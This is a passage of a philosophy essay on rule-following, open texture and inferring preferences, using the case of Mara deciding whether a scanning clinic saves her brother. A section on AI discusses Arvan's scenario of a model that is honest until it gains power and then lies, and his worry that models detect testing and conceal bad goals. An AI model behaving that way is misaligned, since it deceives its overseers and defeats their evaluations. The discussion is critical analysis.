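John McDowell thinks that the sceptic's problem rests on a mistake about understanding. She assumes that whatever is in a person's mind, whether an instruction, a picture or a feeling, needs an interpretation before it can determine what to do. But any interpretation is one more thing in the mind that needs interpreting, so the regress never ends. McDowell rejects the assumption, and attributes this answer to Wittgenstein. Someone who has learned to follow signposts sees where to go when they look at one, without first choosing between theories of what it means. They can do this because they were trained in a shared custom. That custom is already a matter of following rules correctly, so no one has to explain it in terms of behaviour that has no meaning.

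The second half of this reply is harder to accept. McDowell thinks that asking what makes the custom one of adding and not quadding comes from the same mistake, while critics think it remains a fair question. But the account is convincing as a description of what it is like to know how to use a word, since people answer 125 without first ruling out 5.

Mara is also trained in a custom. When her father woke from the anaesthetic, she applied the word "survive" to him without interpreting it first. At the clinic she can't do this. She has to consider several interpretations and look for a reason to prefer one, which is just what McDowell says ordinary speakers don't do. His account easily explains the difference. The custom of adding covers 68 + 57 even for someone who has never done that sum, because anyone with the training can go on without stopping to think. The custom of saying who has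 survived doesn't cover the replica in this way.

Hannah Ginsborg gives a related account that relies less on established customs. For her, a person means something by a word if they are disposed to use it in certain ways and take those uses to be appropriate, without first consulting a rule that makes them so. A child continuing the series 2, 4, 6, 8 can feel that 10 comes next before being able to state the rule. "He survived" might seem appropriate to Mara when she pictures the replica at her kitchen table, but not when she pictures the empty bed at the clinic. On Ginsborg's account, that would leave her without a single way to continue using the word "survived".

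### If adding is a decision too

These replies all have problems, and philosophers have not agreed on how to answer the sceptic. Still, for three reasons, it would be a mistake for someone who accepts the argument about Mara to side with the sceptic, even though doing so would give them premise 2 without further argument.

If no fact about a person ever determines how to go on using a word, then nothing about a cashier determines that 68 + 57 is 125 in her sense of "plus". By premise 3, she has to choose the answer, so adding up a bill involves a new decision, as does every other use of a word. Mara's choice between repairs might still be a decision, but only in the sense in which giving someone their change is one. Nobody thinks that a cashier needs to consult her values to add 68 and 57, or that a calculator imposes preferences of its own by displaying 125.

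The argument about Mara also relies on facts about what she meant, because a repair can match a verdict only if the verdict has definite content. If there is no fact about what Mara meant when she said that her grandmother had not survived, then there is no fact about whether the same-brain repair agrees with her, and Premise 1 makes no sense.

Finally, choosing a repair wouldn't achieve anything if the sceptic is right. Suppose Mara adopts the same-brain repair. The sceptic could say that by "brain" she means the brain in all the patients she has thought about so far and the liver in everybody else. Under Premise 4, people who adopt different repairs value different things. This can be true only if the repair Mara adopts has a definite meaning, and the sceptic denies that anything does.

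A determined defender could accept that all language use is decision. In his 1939 Cambridge lectures, Wittgenstein considered saying that continuing the series 1, 2, 3, 4 is more like a decision than an intuition, but he added that calling it a decision doesn't help, because we all do it the same way. Even if all language use is decision, there is still a large difference between the cashier and Mara that the general paradox can't explain.

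### A concept without its guide

The argument about Mara does not depend on the sceptic. Suppose that dispositions, basic facts or customs make meaning perfectly determinate in ordinary use. Mara meant the persistence of a soul, and because she believed in souls, she treated everything else, such as breathing, a working brain and familiar memories, as evidence that someone's soul was still there. If these signs ever conflicted, the question was which of them was better evidence.

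Once Mara stops believing in souls, the things she took as signs of a soul become candidates for what survival consists in. Her old concept included no ranking of these candidates, because it didn't require any of them for its own sake. A thermometer and a barometer can both help someone predict a storm, but if storms turned out not to exist, it would be strange to ask which instrument had been measuring the real thing. So the concept could have been determinate while Mara believed in souls and still not determine how to apply it afterwards.

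Under this narrower claim, Kripke's point about error becomes a practical problem for Mara. When someone forgets to carry and gets 28, other people can identify the mistake because they have a standard to compare the answer with. Mara needs to know which of her past verdicts were mistakes before she can use her record as a guide. But whether a verdict like the one about the body-swap film was a mistake depends on the repair, so she would have to choose a repair before she could correct her record.

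The narrower claim doesn't hold for every concept with a false presupposition. Chemists once took atoms to be indivisible, and when physicists found parts inside them, everyone kept using the word for the same things. People who learned that the Earth turns still talk about sunrise. Neither change required a difficult decision, because the false belief had done little to guide how people used the word, and the remaining ways of applying it didn't conflict. Whether there is a settled way to keep using a broken concept therefore has to be checked case by case, and Kripke's argument doesn't help with this because it applies equally to all words.

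Mara's belief in souls may have played no more part in most of her past judgments than the belief in indivisible atoms played in the chemists'. She has never seen a soul, and she told the living from the dead by the same signs as neighbours who didn't believe in them. If so, her everyday use of "survive" can continue, and losing the belief does less damage than the narrower claim suggests. But that everyday use still doesn't cover the clinic. It would be incomplete for a different reason, which philosophers had discussed well before Kripke's book.

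### Open texture

In his 1945 essay *Verifiability*, the philosopher Friedrich Waismann imagined seeing a cat in the next room, watching it grow to a gigantic size, and wondering whether it was a strange cat or a new kind of animal. He raised a similar question about a substance that passes every chemical test for gold but gives off a new sort of radiation. The ordinary use of "cat" and "gold" doesn't decide these cases, because nobody had them in mind. Waismann called this feature of concepts open texture. He distinguished it from the vagueness of a word like "heap", which people hesitate over even in familiar cases. More exact rules can reduce vagueness, but no set of rules can cover everything that might happen.

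A word with open texture can still have a clear use in the cases people normally meet, and Waismann didn't conclude that nobody knows what "cat" means. This makes open texture a better model for Mara than quus. It also somewhat supports the idea that people decide the unusual cases. If biologists ever met a cat the size of a house, they would probably consider what it had in common with other cats and then decide how to talk about it.

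| | 68 + 57 | The cat that grows | Mara's brother and the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do competent speakers agree on an answer? | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Did the concept presuppose something false? | No | No | Yes |
| Did the concept seem to provide an answer before? | Yes, and it still does | No, since nobody had considered the case | Yes, wherever the soul went |
| Might answering mean giving up old judgments? | No | No | Yes |

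The comparison has limits, since biologists who extend "cat" can keep all their earlier judgments. Mara also has more at stake. Two biologists who classify the giant animal differently could still agree about everything they want to do with it, but Mara and her sister couldn't agree about what to do for their brother if they adopted repairs that conflict over the scan.

### Rule-following in writing on AI

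Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, makes the strongest claim about AI based on these problems. He argues in the journal *AI & Society*, and in the Scientific American article *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, that nobody can reliably align a large language model with human values. He compares two functions that a model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell humans the truth until midnight on 1 January 2026, when the model gains power over humanity, and then to lie in pursuit of its own goals. All evidence from before that date fits both functions. The date has passed, but any later one would work too. The example follows the pattern of "grue", Nelson Goodman's made-up colour word for things that are green before some date and blue after it. Arvan thinks that research on a model's inner workings can't help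 either, since researchers can only examine a tiny part of the situations the model could face.

This argument relies on the general form of the problem, and it proves too much in the same way. Everything engineers know about steel is consistent with the hypothesis that it will go soft next Tuesday. Every honest friend has behaved exactly like someone who plans to start lying on a particular date. If these facts made it impossible to predict an AI's behaviour reliably, they would also make it impossible to predict the behaviour of bridges and friends. In the Scientific American article, Arvan recommends aligning AI as societies align people, with police, military and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad. But relying on deterrence requires predicting how an AI will respond to incentives it hasn't yet met, and all the evidence for that also comes from the past.

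Arvan also has a better, more specific worry. He says that language models can know when researchers are testing them, and that a model with bad goals would have a reason to hide them until it had more power. This gives people a reason to take the time-limited function seriously, which they don't have for quus. Like the detective's problem with two suspects, this worry is about a fact that the evidence may not reveal, and it doesn't require claiming that such facts don't exist. Mara's problem is separate, because an AI with no hidden goals that had learned exactly what she meant by "survive" would still have to do something when she asked about the clinic.

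Badea and Artus (2021), in *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, start from Wittgenstein's claim that no rule can contain the criteria for its own application. They conclude that any rule or goal can be interpreted in endless ways, and that a clever machine may find a valid interpretation that people would hate. A machine told to make people happy might paralyse their faces into smiles. Adding more rules won't fix this, they argue, because those need interpreting too. The danger grows with the machine's power to affect the world.

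Badea and Artus's best example comes from American football. Players once linked arms in a V in front of the ball carrier and charged down the field together. The rules did not prohibit this "flying wedge". It was effective, dangerous and dull, so the rules were changed to outlaw it. Badea and Artus point out that the rules never mentioned skill or artistry, although these were the reasons for having the game. They think people interpret rules using values from outside the rules, and that a machine would have to learn to do the same.

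The example conflicts with the general paradox. If no rule determined which actions accord with it, there would have been no fact about whether the wedge was legal. Badea and Artus say it was legal, which is why someone had to change the rules. They need only the more modest point that rules written for familiar cases can give bad results in new ones.

Their remedy also assumes that the outside values are not broken themselves. People who loved football could look past the rulebook to what they wanted from the game. Mara can't do quite the same, because survival was one of the things she wanted for its own sake. The family that honoured its ancestors is in an even worse position, because its other rules existed for the ancestors' sake. Badea and Artus note that players sometimes learned what they valued only when a new tactic threatened it. Mara might learn something similar from the clinic,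 but it would be hard to tell whether she had discovered an old value or acquired a new one.

Other philosophers use Wittgenstein to explain how people come to follow rules in the same way. They emphasise training and shared psychological, social and cultural background. With enough shared background, a person told to leave the room and not leave the room might understand that they should stay in their seat and let their mind wander. These philosophers suggest teaching an AI through exact instructions as well as examples of rules in use, drawn from varied groups of people. Their suggestion rests on the ordinary observation that instructions leave things out and practice fills many of the gaps, so it doesn't depend on Kripke's paradox.

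This is good advice for most of what Mara wants. An AI that had learned from her community's practice would know not to console her for her father's death when he had only been under anaesthetic. But her community has no practice with replicas, so the AI can learn from the community's examples only that people hesitate over them. If the AI tells her without hesitation that the clinic will save her brother, it must have got that answer from somewhere else.

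## Whether more facts about the person would settle the choice

To answer Mara's question about the clinic, an AI could look beyond her past judgments. It could ask her about the clinic, predict what she would do there, examine her brain, or work out what she would think after years of reflection. According to premise 2, none of this would single out one repair.

Asking her would be better than waiting for more judgments like those in her record. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a general version of this. If a person leaves the same archive of messages in two possible worlds but prefers different actions in them, any procedure that uses only the archive does no better than a coin toss in at least one world. A reliable statement from the person can help, and so can an experiment that puts them in a new situation.

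### Everything Mara would do

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an AI that already knows a person's whole policy, meaning what the person would do in every possible situation. If the person is Mara, the AI knows whether she would sign at the clinic and can't learn anything more by watching her.

It still doesn't know whether signing would be a mistake. People often act against their own wishes because they panic, miscalculate or follow a habit. To find out what Mara wants, the AI has to separate her policy into two parts. One is a reward function R, which gives each action in each situation a number from −1 to 1 according to how much she wants it. The other is a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all her rationality and all her biases. A planner and a reward function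 are compatible with her policy π if

$$p(R) = \pi$$

The policy π that the AI observes does not rule out any reward function R. For every R, some planner produces π, because a planner can ignore R and output π. This is the whole proof, which Armstrong and Mindermann call trivial.

Suppose Mara would agree to a routine operation for her brother, take the slower of two buses to the hospital, and refuse to let the clinic scan him. Each row below explains all three actions.

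| What Mara wants | How she acts on it |
|---|---|
| Her brother's brain to go on working, and a quick journey | Sensibly, except that she misreads bus timetables |
| Someone with her brother's memories and character to go on living, and a quick journey | Sensibly, except that she misreads bus timetables and panics at strange machines |
| Whatever she does at each moment, slow bus included | She always does what she wants most at that moment |
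| To avoid whatever she does at each moment | She always does what she wants least at that moment |
| Nothing | She follows fixed habits that would be the same whatever she wanted |
| Her brother's brain to stop working, and a slow journey | She does what the Mara in the top row would do |

The last row comes from reversing both signs in the top row. For any planner p, Armstrong and Mindermann define its negative, −p, as the planner that treats every reward function as its opposite, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Applying the reversed planner to the reversed reward function then gives

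$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

A Mara who wants her brother dead and gets everything backwards would therefore do exactly what a loving Mara does.

An AI that can't rule out any reward function can't be sure of avoiding serious harm. Whatever it does on the person's behalf, the loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

The top two rows are enough for the argument about Mara, even though nobody would take most of the rows seriously. The AI should respect her refusal if the brain row is right, but calm her down and ask again if the memory row is right.

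### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't settle what a person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running a compatible pair's planner on its reward function recovers the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. The strange pairs are hardly more complex than the policy, so they are among the simplest available. To describe the Mara who wants nothing, for example, a programmer writes down her policy, adds an instruction to follow it regardless, and sets every reward to zero. Reversing both signs also takes only a few extra instructions, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a person's wants from their opposites.

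A sensible pair probably needs a much longer program. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account of these people has to include the size of each bias. People also disagree, between and within cultures, about what counts as a bias, so the policy alone doesn't seem to supply this information. Armstrong and Mindermann present this part of the argument as a conjecture. The rest of the argument depends on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible pair has the shortest program.

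Other measures of simplicity don't avoid the problem. The strange pairs still count as simple if the measure includes a program's running time as well as its length. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the simplest strange pairs, but it should allow others that mix them.

In the bus example, simplicity favours the brain row over the memory row, which needs an extra bias. But it favours the Mara who wants nothing over both. Anyone who uses simplicity to decide about the clinic has to explain why they apply it only after excluding the strange rows.

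### Assumptions that do the work

People easily throw out the strange rows, and they often agree about what someone else wants. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what a person is likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these "normative assumptions" and argue that observation alone can't supply them.

Economists rely on such assumptions too. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes research on professional tennis players. The researchers assumed that a server wants to win the game and restricted the form the server's beliefs could take. This let them infer how the server thought different serves affected the chance of winning. A server who wanted to lose and mistakenly believed the opposite about each serve's effect would have hit the same shots. That alternative is implausible, but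 observing more serves wouldn't rule it out.

Similar assumptions could help with Mara. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes a practical way to learn how behaviour relates to goals, using behaviour collected on tasks where researchers already know the goal. An AI could observe Mara when a frightening machine offers her brother ordinary surgery, which every repair counts as saving him. If she signs calmly, panic at strange machines becomes a poor explanation of her refusal at the clinic. This inference reasonably assumes that her weaknesses are much the same in both places. With that assumption, her behaviour could count heavily against the memory repair, although a determined defender of that repair could still propose a bias that affects her only at the clinic.

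Her answers to direct questions have the same weakness. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers people who choose between pairs of options, and separates how much they value each option from how much attention they pay to that value and from any default they fall back on. In its model, the log-odds ℓ of choosing option i over option j are

$$\ell = \beta\,(v_i - v_j) + \eta$$

where the v's are the values of the options, β is attention and η is the default. Suppose that an AI asks Mara on many different days whether to scan her brother or leave him untreated, and she chooses the scan 88% of the time. The log-odds are then about 2. With β set to 1, she might value the scan 1 unit more than leaving him untreated and have a default of 1 in favour of saying yes. Or she might value it 1 unit less and have a default of 3, perhaps because she finds it hard to refuse a doctor. Asking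 her another thousand times wouldn't distinguish these explanations.

Stronger assumptions let an observer infer more about an agent's preferences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies agents that are still learning to act well. If an observer assumes only that the agent is "no-regret", roughly that its average shortfall from the best fixed way of acting shrinks towards zero, they can generally infer only its preferred action in each situation. If they also assume that the agent chooses worse actions less often, following a particular mathematical pattern, they can estimate how much it values the other actions. The paper notes that real people don't fit this pattern perfectly, because that would require estimating the value of every action without error.

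Even if we assume that Mara is a good planner, some ambiguity remains. As *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains, an observer who knows how a person plans can determine their rewards only up to a "potential". This is like a deposit that the person receives on entering a situation and returns, with interest, on leaving it. These deposits change the rewards without changing which actions are best. They can matter if the environment changes, however, because two reward functions that predict the same behaviour in one environment may predict different behaviour in another. Observing someone in enough environments can remove this ambiguity if they are a good planner, but it can't show whether they are one.

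### What behaviour leaves out

The theorem is about behaviour alone, so Mara could still have wants, and someone who could look inside her might be able to identify them. An appendix to the same paper gives an example of how looking inside could help.

Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. This is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. If she wants money, she may have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. If she is in love with Bob and wants to flatter him by letting him win, she may have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. The two wants are opposites in this hand, but they lead to the same action. Someone who could tell whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner would know what she wanted, provided they had correctly identified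 the parts of her brain that represent each.

Evolution might provide evidence too, since natural selection makes some wants more likely than others. Armstrong and Mindermann warn against taking this too far, because people's goals aren't the same as evolution's. Inferences from evolution also depend on already knowing what other evolved creatures want. Natural selection may explain why Mara cares about her brother, but a relative's body, brain and memories stayed together throughout human evolution, so selection would not have favoured caring about one of them rather than another.

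Mara's reasons are harder to classify. Her words are behaviour, and a strange enough planner can account for any sentence. But the thoughts that led her to refuse are part of how she reached the decision, like Alice's calculation. If she refused because she pictured her brother dead in the next room, that counts against the memory repair more than the refusal alone.

### A complete description of her brain

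Charlie Steiner, who writes about value learning, thinks that even evidence of this kind can fail to settle the choice. In *Goodhart*, the last post in his series "Reducing Goodhart", he argues that several accounts of what a person wants can all be acceptable models of the same physical system. Inferring preferences from the atoms that make up a person requires choosing a way to model the person and their surroundings. He doesn't think that one of these models is the true one, so he rejects treating the choice as ordinary uncertainty about which is true.

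Imagine that neuroscientists have a complete map of Mara's brain and can predict all her thoughts. They find that sitting with a replica of her brother would produce the same warmth she feels with him now, and that thinking of his scanned body would produce the grief she felt for her grandmother. In one model of Mara, the warmth shows what she wants and the grief is a reflex. In another, the grief shows what she wants and the warmth is just her response to a familiar face. In a third, she wants two conflicting things. All three models include the same facts about every neuron but differ in which processes count as her wanting something.

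Alice's case was easier because a single calculation led to her decision. Steiner's claim is most convincing when several processes favor different decisions, and he hasn't shown that this happens in every open case. One reader of the series objected that its arguments show only that a person's values are hard to infer, and that a good set of values could still be there to find. This is a fair criticism of the general claim. The argument about Mara depends only on the narrower claim that her brain is divided about the clinic, though a map might show that it isn't.

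Another objection applies to the whole approach. An aligned AI is supposed to act on what a person wants. If there is no fact about what someone wants overall, there seems to be no fact about whether an AI is aligned with them, and so nothing for alignment researchers to solve. Since there plainly is a problem to solve, there must be a fact about what people want overall.

Steiner's answer begins with Goodhart's law, the principle that pursuing a measure can stop it from serving its purpose. For example, if trainers reward dolphins for each piece of rubbish they collect, the dolphins may learn to tear the rubbish into smaller pieces. People usually describe such failures by comparing the measure with someone's true values. Steiner proposes comparing inferred values with other inferred values instead. On this view, an AI can go wrong by modelling people in ways they disapprove of, settling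 disagreements between models in ways they dislike, or pushing the world into a state where it no longer makes sense to describe people as having preferences.

This answers most of the objection. An AI that let Mara's brother die of appendicitis to save her the cost of an operation would be misaligned because it would act against every acceptable model of what she wants, even if no model is uniquely correct. At the clinic, signing is the right choice under some acceptable models but not others, so comparing the choice with them doesn't settle it. Something is missing there, as the objection claims, but it doesn't follow that the missing thing is a hidden fact.

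Steiner suggests that an AI should be cautious about moving the world into situations where the models give different answers. A reader replied that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, because the future differs from the past. Mara's situation is harder, because leaving her brother alone is no safer than scanning him. If the memory repair is right, doing nothing lets him die when the clinic could have saved him.

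### Why anyone should idealize

Many philosophers would look instead to what Mara would want under better conditions. Subjectivists about well-being think something is good for a person because the person wants it. Most of them count only the wants the person would have with full information, or after some other improvement. This suggests that the right repair is the one Mara would choose after idealized reflection.

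What people want now can be a poor guide to what is good for them when they lack relevant facts. Someone who loves their new puppy might not know that it is a robot with no feelings. Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that the marriage would fail.

In a 2005 paper, *Why Idealize?*, David Enoch asked what entitles a subjectivist to make this correction. He compared it with charging a watch's battery, which people do because the correct time doesn't depend on the watch. If the correct time were whatever the watch showed, there would be no reason to charge it. Enoch thought that if wanting something makes it good, subjectivists similarly have no reason to prefer improved wants to actual ones. He suspected them of adding the improvements to avoid embarrassing results, but he allowed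 that a subjectivist who openly proposes to revise everyday thinking about value is in a better position.

Sobel replies that a want based on a false picture isn't fully a want for the real thing. The woman wants the marriage she imagines, not the one she would have. Information lets her respond to the actual marriage, and this doesn't assume that anything is good independently of what she wants. Sobel compares it to finding out which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might cleanse the person's palate between flavours and vary the order of tasting. They can choose these precautions without knowing which flavour the person will prefer, or believing that any flavour is best apart from what the person likes.

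The reply gives Mara a good reason to correct her picture of the clinic. If she imagines the replica as a talking photograph, her refusal isn't a response to what the clinic would really produce. Enoch wasn't satisfied, and answered Sobel in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Dale Dorsey, a philosopher at the University of Kansas, argues that both critics and defenders have overlooked how different the roles of idealization can be.

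Mara needs reflection both to correct her picture of the options and to choose between repairs if an accurate picture leaves her torn. Sobel's argument supports the first use, but it gives no reason to prefer one way of choosing between repairs over another.

Even the first job is difficult. For Sobel, the information is meant to give people an accurate forecast of what each option would be like. Mara can have such a forecast of her own life with the replica, but nobody can forecast what the scan would be like for her brother without first deciding between the repairs. Under the memory repair, he would wake up feeling well. Under the brain repair, he would experience nothing afterwards, and someone else would wake up.

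### What information leaves open

Suppose Mara learns everything there is to know about the clinic and its patients. Some of this might change her mind, especially if she has never met a replica. But if she can't work out what to want for its own sake from knowing every step of the procedure, more facts of the same kind may not help either.

Mara would also need a very different mind to be fully informed, because no human brain could hold all the facts. The idealized Mara might then think in ways the real one couldn't follow. It would seem odd to settle what an ant wants by giving it a brain big enough to understand physics and then asking it. The method suits Mara much better than an ant, but the more her mind has to change, the less clear it is that the answer is hers.

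The order in which she learns things might also matter. In one version of her reflection, she spends a month with families who live happily with replicas, and then watches the machine destroy a body. In another, she watches the machine first. She ends up with the same facts both times, but what she sees first may shape how she interprets what she sees second. Sobel noticed a related problem in earlier work. A person can't learn what each of their possible first kisses would be like, because after one kiss they are no longer someone who has never been kissed.

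There is some evidence that order affects people's views of their own values. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1983 study in which people's assessments changed with the order of the questions. They also cite a 1974 study in which some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other side. Both effects were found in people answering questions in a study, so they are weak evidence of what would happen over years of careful thought, but they make it unsafe to assume that order wouldn't matter.

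It can also be hard to tell learning from being changed. After a month with a replica, Mara would probably grow fond of it, whether or not it was the person it resembled. People normally distrust an influence that would work regardless of the truth, but they come to love their families and home towns in much the same way. Mara wouldn't dismiss her love for her brother just because she would have loved a different brother too. If she came to see the replica as her brother, she would describe the month as an education, while her sister, who stayed at home, might say that Mara had talked herself into it.

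### Choosing the procedure

Someone who relies on idealized reflection therefore has to specify which kind, and might try to do so without appealing to anything about Mara. Philosophers often recommend calmness, vivid imagination, empathy, and a balance between general principles and judgments about cases. These sound sensible, but it isn't clear why reflecting in a calm hour by her brother's bed is better than reflecting in a desperate one. In science, people can test a way of reasoning by whether it leads to the truth. That test isn't available here if only reflection itself makes a repair correct. Someone who proposes using the ways of reasoning that work in science would still need to explain why those should govern what Mara cares about.

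A second possibility is to let Mara's actual attitudes determine which procedure is right for her. If she trusts a year of solitary thought, then that is the right procedure. But she may be as divided about this as she is about the clinic, and trust her sister's advice on some days and her own feelings on others. This approach also gives her views about how to think authority over her views about her brother, though both are just attitudes she has. She could also be wrong about the procedure. Suppose that a year alone would leave her indifferent to whether her brother lives. If she learned this in advance, she might well decide that she had chosen a bad procedure, and it would be strange to rule out that change of mind.

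Letting an idealized Mara choose the procedure, as this suggests, brings back the original question, because someone has to decide how to idealize her. Similarly, a club that can't agree on a voting system can't settle the matter by a vote, because it would first need a system for that vote. Requiring the idealized Mara to approve of the procedure that produced her doesn't help much, because a brainwashed person may be grateful for having been brainwashed. Adding more checks leads to a regress. If ten copies of Mara spend a thousand years reviewing each step, we can still ask why there aren't a hundred copies, and who checks the work of the ten.

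### Agreement between procedures

None of this would matter if every reasonable procedure led Mara to the same repair, whether she started with the replicas or the machine, and whether she thought alone or with her sister. There would then be a fact about what she would conclude on reflection, and premise 2 would be false for that choice. Nobody has shown that this can't happen. The split among philosophers over the teletransporter is only weak evidence against it, because the question is what Mara would conclude from her own starting point.

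A defender of idealized reflection can also accept some indeterminacy. Nobody can say exactly how few hairs make a man bald, but some men are plainly bald. Likewise, the procedures may give different answers about the clinic and still all imply that Mara would be making a mistake if she refused her brother a cheap operation for appendicitis. This is a good defence of idealized reflection as a guide to most of life. But like Steiner's comparison between models, idealized reflection gives no answer where the acceptable candidates differ.

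Some people go further and argue that Mara should reflect as though the procedures agree. If they do agree, she gains by following one of them, and if they don't, all the results are equally good and she loses nothing. But a person with firm convictions does have something to lose, because following a poorly understood procedure might take those convictions away. Mara has no firm conviction about scans, so the advice suits her better than most people. However, her brother is dying, and while she reflects he may reach the point where the clinic can't scan him.

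### Mara's three open cases

Behaviour might be enough to settle the brain transplant case. Suppose Mara would go home with the patient in the new body, hand over the house keys, and feel no need to mourn, whether she was rested or exhausted. If we make the ordinary assumption that her mistakes don't vary wildly from case to case, this would be strong evidence against the same-organism repair. It wouldn't distinguish between the other two repairs, since both imply that the patient survives in the new body.

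We would learn less from Mara's behaviour in the case of an illness that erases memory and character. If she would keep visiting her sister every Sunday, she might think her sister was still there, or she might be keeping a promise to someone she believed was gone. The two Alices also make the same move for different reasons. Evidence about Mara's brain activity during the visits could distinguish the two explanations, and a clear answer would favour either the brain repair or the memory repair for this case.

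A clear answer there might carry over to the scan. If it doesn't, the scan is the case most likely to need idealized reflection. Mara might be refusing only because she expects the replica to be a hollow imitation, and she might sign once she had met a few replicas, whatever order she learned things in. If so, a fact about her would favour the memory repair at the clinic. But if she would sign after meeting the replicas first and refuse after watching the machine first, with the same facts both times, what she would conclude doesn't favour either answer. Premise 2 would then hold for her decision about her brother, unless there is some reason to prefer one order.

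## Whether choosing a repair is a decision or a discovery

Suppose that Mara's reflection does come out both ways, depending on what she sees first. The argument then needs premise 3, that where no fact settles a question someone has to choose the answer, and premise 4, that the choice among repairs is evaluative. Both are easy to accept too quickly, because three different claims about Mara sound alike:

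- Ignorance: nobody can tell which repair is right.
- No right answer: no repair is right.
- Value choice: Mara has to choose a repair by consulting her values.

Not knowing the right answer doesn't mean there isn't one, as with the detective whose evidence fits two suspects. To conclude that no repair is right, someone has to show both that the facts about Mara support different repairs and that only facts about her could make a repair right. Her two courses of reflection are evidence for the first claim but not for the second, which is a theory about what values are.

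The lack of a right answer also doesn't by itself require anyone to make a value choice. Lady Macbeth says that she has nursed a baby, but Shakespeare's play doesn't settle how many children she had. Readers can leave the number open, but a director who wants her children on stage has to pick one. Premise 3 is therefore too strong, and holds only when someone has to act in a way that depends on the answer. Mara has to act, since doing nothing lets her brother die, but she only has to choose what to do. She could sign the form without coming to believe that the replica will be her brother, just as the director can cast two children without claiming that Shakespeare had two in mind.

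Premise 4 is true, but it doesn't establish the conclusion by itself. People who adopt different repairs value different things, but this describes the result of the choice, not how they make it. A coin toss or a different upbringing could also leave Mara with different values. Discoveries change what people care about too, as when someone learns that lobsters feel pain and stops boiling them alive. To reach the conclusion, a defender of the argument has to add that Mara isn't discovering anything and that tossing a coin would be the wrong way to choose.

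Whether Mara doesn't know which repair is right or no repair is right affects what she should do. Suppose that her brother has three weeks to live, that the clinic must scan him today, and that a replica could expect to live thirty years. If Mara is ignorant and gives the memory repair one chance in ten of being right, signing adds three years to her brother's life on average and takes away less than three weeks. She has a strong reason to sign even though she thinks the clinic will probably kill him. If no repair is right, there is nothing for the one in ten to be the probability of, so it can only be a measure of how much she wants the memory repair to count, which is what she was trying to decide.

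### Heat and the three agents

In the Arbital article that recommends carrying values over to whatever a valued thing consists of, Yudkowsky imagines people who value warmth for its own sake. They want the world to be warm, not just to feel warm. Then scientists prove that heat is the disordered kinetic energy of particles. Picturing moving particles gives nobody a cosy feeling, and some people conclude in despair that heat doesn't exist.

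Physics shows that heat isn't one of the basic ingredients of the universe. Yudkowsky thinks people who despair at this have added a claim about values to the science, namely that only basic heat could be worth wanting. He recommends accepting that the heat is right there in the warm water. Because people's emotions don't respond automatically to particles, he also recommends that they make a habit of imagining warmth whenever they think about the particles.

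He then compares three agents:

- A confused agent still has its feelings about warmth, doesn't know what to do with them, and wants to resolve the tension.
- An agent that values nothing here has erased those feelings and has no wish to get them back.
- An agent that values the physical replacement feels about kinetic energy as people used to feel about warmth.

Both agents that have resolved the tension are consistent, and neither wants to change. Yudkowsky concedes that the confused agent therefore can't use a desire for coherence to choose which of them to become. He can only appeal to the intuitions it already has, and he expects it to find valuing nothing the less sensible outcome. He adds that people may be lucky that they can't rewrite their own minds, because someone persuaded by an argument to give up warmth still has the old feelings and may later change their mind.

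This concession extends to rival repairs, since a Mara who cares about brains and a Mara who cares about memories would both be stable. But something other than coherence could settle the matter, and Yudkowsky's own appeal relies on the confused agent leaning one way. With heat, nearly everyone leans the same way and there is only one serious candidate for what heat consists of, so it would be odd to say that people who still enjoy the summer after learning what heat is have made a decision. Mara's case is closer to his variation on the example, in which people had grouped the heat of chilli peppers with the heat of a fireplace and valued both as warmth. Once they learn that the two are physically different, it is no longer obvious which should keep the old value.

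Yudkowsky also considers people who believed that heat was a fluid called caloric and came to think they valued the fluid. When they learn that there is no caloric, they can go back to the feeling they had before they adopted the theory, instead of looking for the nearest thing to caloric, such as electricity. Someone who thought that goodness was whatever God wanted can do the same with their moral feelings if they stop believing in God.

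Mara could try this too. As a small child, before anyone had told her about souls, she wanted her mother to come home. But the mother who came home had the same body, brain and memories as the one who had left, so that desire doesn't support any repair over the others. Going back can also discard too much. Yudkowsky notes that Christian theology helped to turn people against slavery, and that someone who discarded every belief with a false premise in its history might lose the belief that everyone has rights. He allows that several policies about how much to discard are consistent, so the confused agent has to choose among those as well.

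### Better and worse replacements

Scientists and mathematicians often replace concepts without claiming to have found the true one. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this explication. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication*, he wanted a replacement to be similar to the old concept, exact, simple, and fruitful (useful for stating many general laws or theorems). No exact concept can perfectly capture an inexact one, so Carnap concluded that a replacement can't be correct or incorrect, only more or less satisfactory.

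The encyclopedia's example is the word "planet". After astronomers had found several objects similar to the known planets, the International Astronomical Union adopted a definition in 2006. A planet must orbit the Sun, have enough gravity to make itself nearly round, and have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Pluto fails the last condition. The astronomers' discoveries did not show that Pluto had never been a planet.

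Mathematics provides a purer case. An ordered pair (x, y) is two things taken in order, and mathematicians need only one thing from it:

$$(x, y) = (z, w) \text{ exactly when } x = z \text{ and } y = w$$

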